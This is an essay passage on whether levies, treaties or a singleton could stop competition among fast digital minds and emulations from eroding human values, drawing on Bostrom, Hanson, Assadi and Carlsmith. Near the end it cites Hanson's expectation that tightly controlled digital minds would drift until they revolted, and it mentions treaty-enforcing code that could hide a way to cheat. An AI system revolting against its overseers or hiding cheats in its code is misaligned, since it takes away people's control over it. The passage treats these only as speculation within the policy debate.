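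A rule that protects human-descended minds must also define which minds qualify. A test of ancestry is easy to apply if records are good, but it would protect an unconscious collection of modules whose first ancestor was a person. A test of traits would exclude that collection, but might admit an AI that loved music and friendship but had no human ancestor. Bostrom would probably accept that AI, because he cares about consciousness and valued activities rather than descent, but someone who wants their own family line to continue would not.

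There is probably no sharp boundary to what counts as human, since people today still qualify despite differing greatly from their ancestors of 10,000 years ago. A reasonable minimum is that the mind is conscious, cares about some of what people care about, and can still decide what to do with the hardware. Rules could be loose about everything else. But any mind that wants the subsidy has an incentive to pass the test using as few resources as possible, and nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness.

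### Why one region may not be enough

The measures need different enforcers, and they tend to fail in different ways.

| Measure | Main cost | Who must enforce it | Likely failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levy on fast wealth | Slower total growth | A tax office that can audit fast agents | Wealth moves abroad, or recipients spend the money |
| Reserved claim on new hardware | Less reason to build | Inspectors who can measure computing power | Builders hide machines or hand over poor ones |
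| Permits to build | Growth that people give up | Most countries with chip factories | One country leaves the agreement |
| Limits on copying | Freedom to have descendants | Everyone who rents out hardware | Unregistered copies |
| Ban on locust-like agents | Inspection of minds | Everyone who can create a mind | One hidden lineage |
| Restricted exchange with agents | Lost trade | Regulators at every point of exchange | Companies open private routes |
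| Inherited values | Less freedom to change | Each generation, or a stored original | Gradual drift, or no change at all |

Bostrom argues that only a singleton could make such measures last. A single region might control evolution inside its borders, but any policy that didn't maximise production would make it grow more slowly than regions without the policy. Selection would then act on regions instead of individuals. The slower region might even abandon its policy early because it could foresee being outcompeted.

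The levy formula shows how fast this would happen. Suppose two regions start equally rich, and fast owners' wealth grows at 7% a year while slow owners' grows at 2%. In the first region, slow owners hold 10% of the wealth, and the region charges the 0.5% levy. The second has only fast owners and no levy. The first region grows at 6.5% a year and the second at 7%, so the levy has replaced a five-point gap between fast and slow owners with a half-point gap between the regions.

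| | Slow owners' share of the world's wealth at the start | After 100 years | After 500 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No levy | 5% | 0.04% | Practically nothing |
| Levy in one region | 5% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Levy in both regions, paid to the same owners | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Bostrom is right about the long run, but in this example a local levy preserves about a hundred times as much of the share over the first century. The levy would achieve much less in Hanson's economy. If wealth doubled every month and slow owners added nothing, a region that reserved 10% for them would fall behind by a factor of two every ten months.

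These figures also assume that the fast owners don't move their capital. If they can move it to a region without a levy, the tax base may disappear at once, which is why Growiec and colleagues think most such taxes need international coordination. They mention a proposal to base companies' payments on their sales within a country, so that moving the head office wouldn't reduce what they owe. This works as long as companies want the country's customers, but companies that sell mostly to fast agents may not want them.

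### Alliances and strongholds

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi tests the claim about singletons more broadly. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers won the fights over land. Assadi thinks a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence could prevent such a future.

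Agreements can work without a central ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved one spot along each day. They watched each other, so they needed no outside police. Fast agents would be harder to watch than fishing boats, and any advantage they gained by cheating would compound.

Assadi discusses two ways to make promises more reliable. Countries could put money in escrow and lose it if they broke an agreement. In the two-region example, a region that secretly dropped the levy would be about 5% richer after ten years, so a deposit larger than that gain might deter cheating if inspectors could detect it in time. The rivals could also jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement automatically. But each side would have to trust the shared code, which could hide a way to cheat. Entrants in a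 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear warheads honestly while cheating. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

Bostrom can accept much of this, because he counts a permanent alliance as a kind of singleton. His other examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, and a widely shared moral code that enforces itself. "Only a singleton" therefore excludes less than it seems to. An alliance might recruit enforcers who are hard to corrupt, such as copies of one trusted emulation. Shulman thinks superorganisms could help solve global coordination problems, but that they also increase the risk of overriding human values.

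Easily defended territory is a more serious alternative, since the holders of a region that can't be conquered can ignore their rivals' growth. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. The islanders kept their land, but their share of the world's people and wealth became tiny. Strong defence prevents extinction, but it protects a share only once others have stopped growing, for example because no unclaimed resources are left.

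Assadi estimates the chance of an evolutionary future by multiplying the probabilities that each of the three protections will be absent, given that the previous ones are absent. Someone who puts each probability at 50% should put the chance of that future at 12.5% or more, leaving aside extinction and an AI takeover. This is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. A government that lasted a million years and then broke up would have covered only a small part of the time Earth can support life.

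### The dangers of control

An authority strong enough to stop every rival from growing could also silence their objections. Carlsmith warns that people who ask for more central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it and may get a much worse one. The dangers he lists are full totalitarian rule, incompetence, stagnation, and a uniform culture that no longer explores or learns. A monopoly can also suppress newcomers simply because they would do better. Bostrom admits that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

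Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks a world dictatorship could outlast any earlier dictatorship. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could stagnate scientifically without losing a war. Stagnation might help it, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. Assadi also cites Hanson's worry about "rot". Companies, laws and software all seem to decay with age, and a world government would have no competitor to replace it when it decayed.

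A singleton's mistakes could last as long as tyranny. If its rulers wrongly decided that emulations aren't conscious, they might exclude emulations from the protected share and delete billions of people, and no other country would be left to show them their error. Bostrom replies that a singleton could be a minimal structure that allows experiments and steps in only when one threatens its constitution. But someone still has to judge which experiments are threats, and a ruler who fears losing power will count many of them as threats.

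Carlsmith isn't sure such control is possible. It would need great foresight, and selection happens at many levels, including inside any body meant to prevent it. Officials there who seek more power may rise faster than those who don't.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Suppose control has a 20% chance of ending in a permanent tyranny worth nothing, and otherwise preserves everything people care about. On average it preserves 80% of that value, so it is better than competition only if competition would destroy more than 20%. Carlsmith argues that a world of locusts might be less bleak than the name suggests, because its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself. He is less hopeful about pleasure and kindness to the weak. He still concludes that the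 best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from locust-like values.

### Are present values worth protecting?

Hanson objects to the aim itself, arguing in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that human values are already drifting in a harmful direction. A few centuries ago the world had many separate cultures, and famine, war or disease often destroyed those with bad habits. Today cultures change faster, resemble each other more, and rarely die out. This harms shared norms and ideas about status, which improve mainly when whole cultures compete, but not music or technology, where people can try new versions within a single culture. Hanson sees falling fertility as one result. He estimates that innovation will stop after just over another half-century's worth of progress at past rates.

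Digital minds could replace the missing people, but they would inherit our drifting culture. Hanson expects them to face much stronger selection, because subsistence wages would make poverty and war serious threats again. If people controlled them tightly, this selection couldn't correct the drift, and both groups would keep drifting until the digital minds revolted. He would let digital minds change their values about as much as biological people would have changed theirs, even if the change came much sooner.

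Bostrom answers part of this by arguing that fitness doesn't make a victory good. If a plague killed every mammal, the germ would have proved fitter, but nobody should call that a good outcome. A norm such as letting people choose to have few children can likewise be maladaptive and still worth keeping. Hanson's cure for drift is the same process Bostrom fears, because minds at subsistence wages would lose any custom that didn't pay for itself.

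But Hanson's argument does count against freezing today's values. Fixing the values of 1700 would have preserved widespread support for slavery. A levy or a reserved claim avoids this problem better than a stored overseer or built-in obedience, because it gives human-descended minds resources without fixing their values. Those values could still drift until nobody in the trust wanted music or friendship. To prevent that, someone would have to decide which changes count as losses, and Hanson doubts that people living now are good judges.
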